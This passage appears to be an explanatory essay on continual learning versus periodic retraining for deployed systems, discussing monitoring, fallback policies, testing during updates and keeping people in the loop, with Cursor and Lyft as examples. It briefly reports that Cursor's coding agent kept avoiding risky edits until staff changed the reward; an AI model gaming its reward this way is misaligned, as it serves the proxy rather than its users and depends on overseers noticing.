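A retraining schedule misses sudden changes, so monitoring should also trigger retraining or a return to the old system when needed. Each new version needs testing because the latest data may reflect a faulty sensor or an unusual sale.

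### Whether deployed systems should keep learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. Their argument applies when a system still receives a trustworthy reward after launch and its environment is too complex for training to find the best policy. A fixed policy then wastes information about its own mistakes. Periodic retraining recovers some of the lost performance, but performance falls again until people decide to intervene. The researchers accept that a fixed policy is enough for a solved game such as checkers.

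The main real-world examples, Cursor's Tab model and Lyft's driver matching, show that a company can learn from live feedback and profit from it, but neither includes a comparison between continual learning and frequent retraining. Cursor releases a new fixed model about every two hours, which could itself count as frequent retraining. Lyft compared its system with an older matching method, not with a frozen copy of the learned values. These cases are therefore stronger evidence for updating often than for removing people from the decision to update.

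The main objection to updating a deployed policy is safety. Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before launch, but each update makes those tests less relevant. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can also become unsafe when conditions change, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. This answer is convincing for gradual wear in a machine, but less so when the reward is wrong. Cursor's coding agent, for example, kept avoiding risky edits until staff noticed and changed the reward.

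Test results are harder to interpret when the policy changes during the test. If a policy updates daily and a controlled comparison takes two weeks, the result is an average over 14 policies, and the company will next run a fifteenth. The comparison tests the updating procedure more than any particular policy, so the company also needs limits on what a single update can change.

Gazi and colleagues describe a compromise for systems that interact with people. The algorithm learns during each deployment, and between deployments people analyse the data and revise the algorithm. This approach seems the better default where mistakes are serious or the reward is a rough proxy. Updating every few hours is easier to justify for code suggestions, which a programmer can easily reject.
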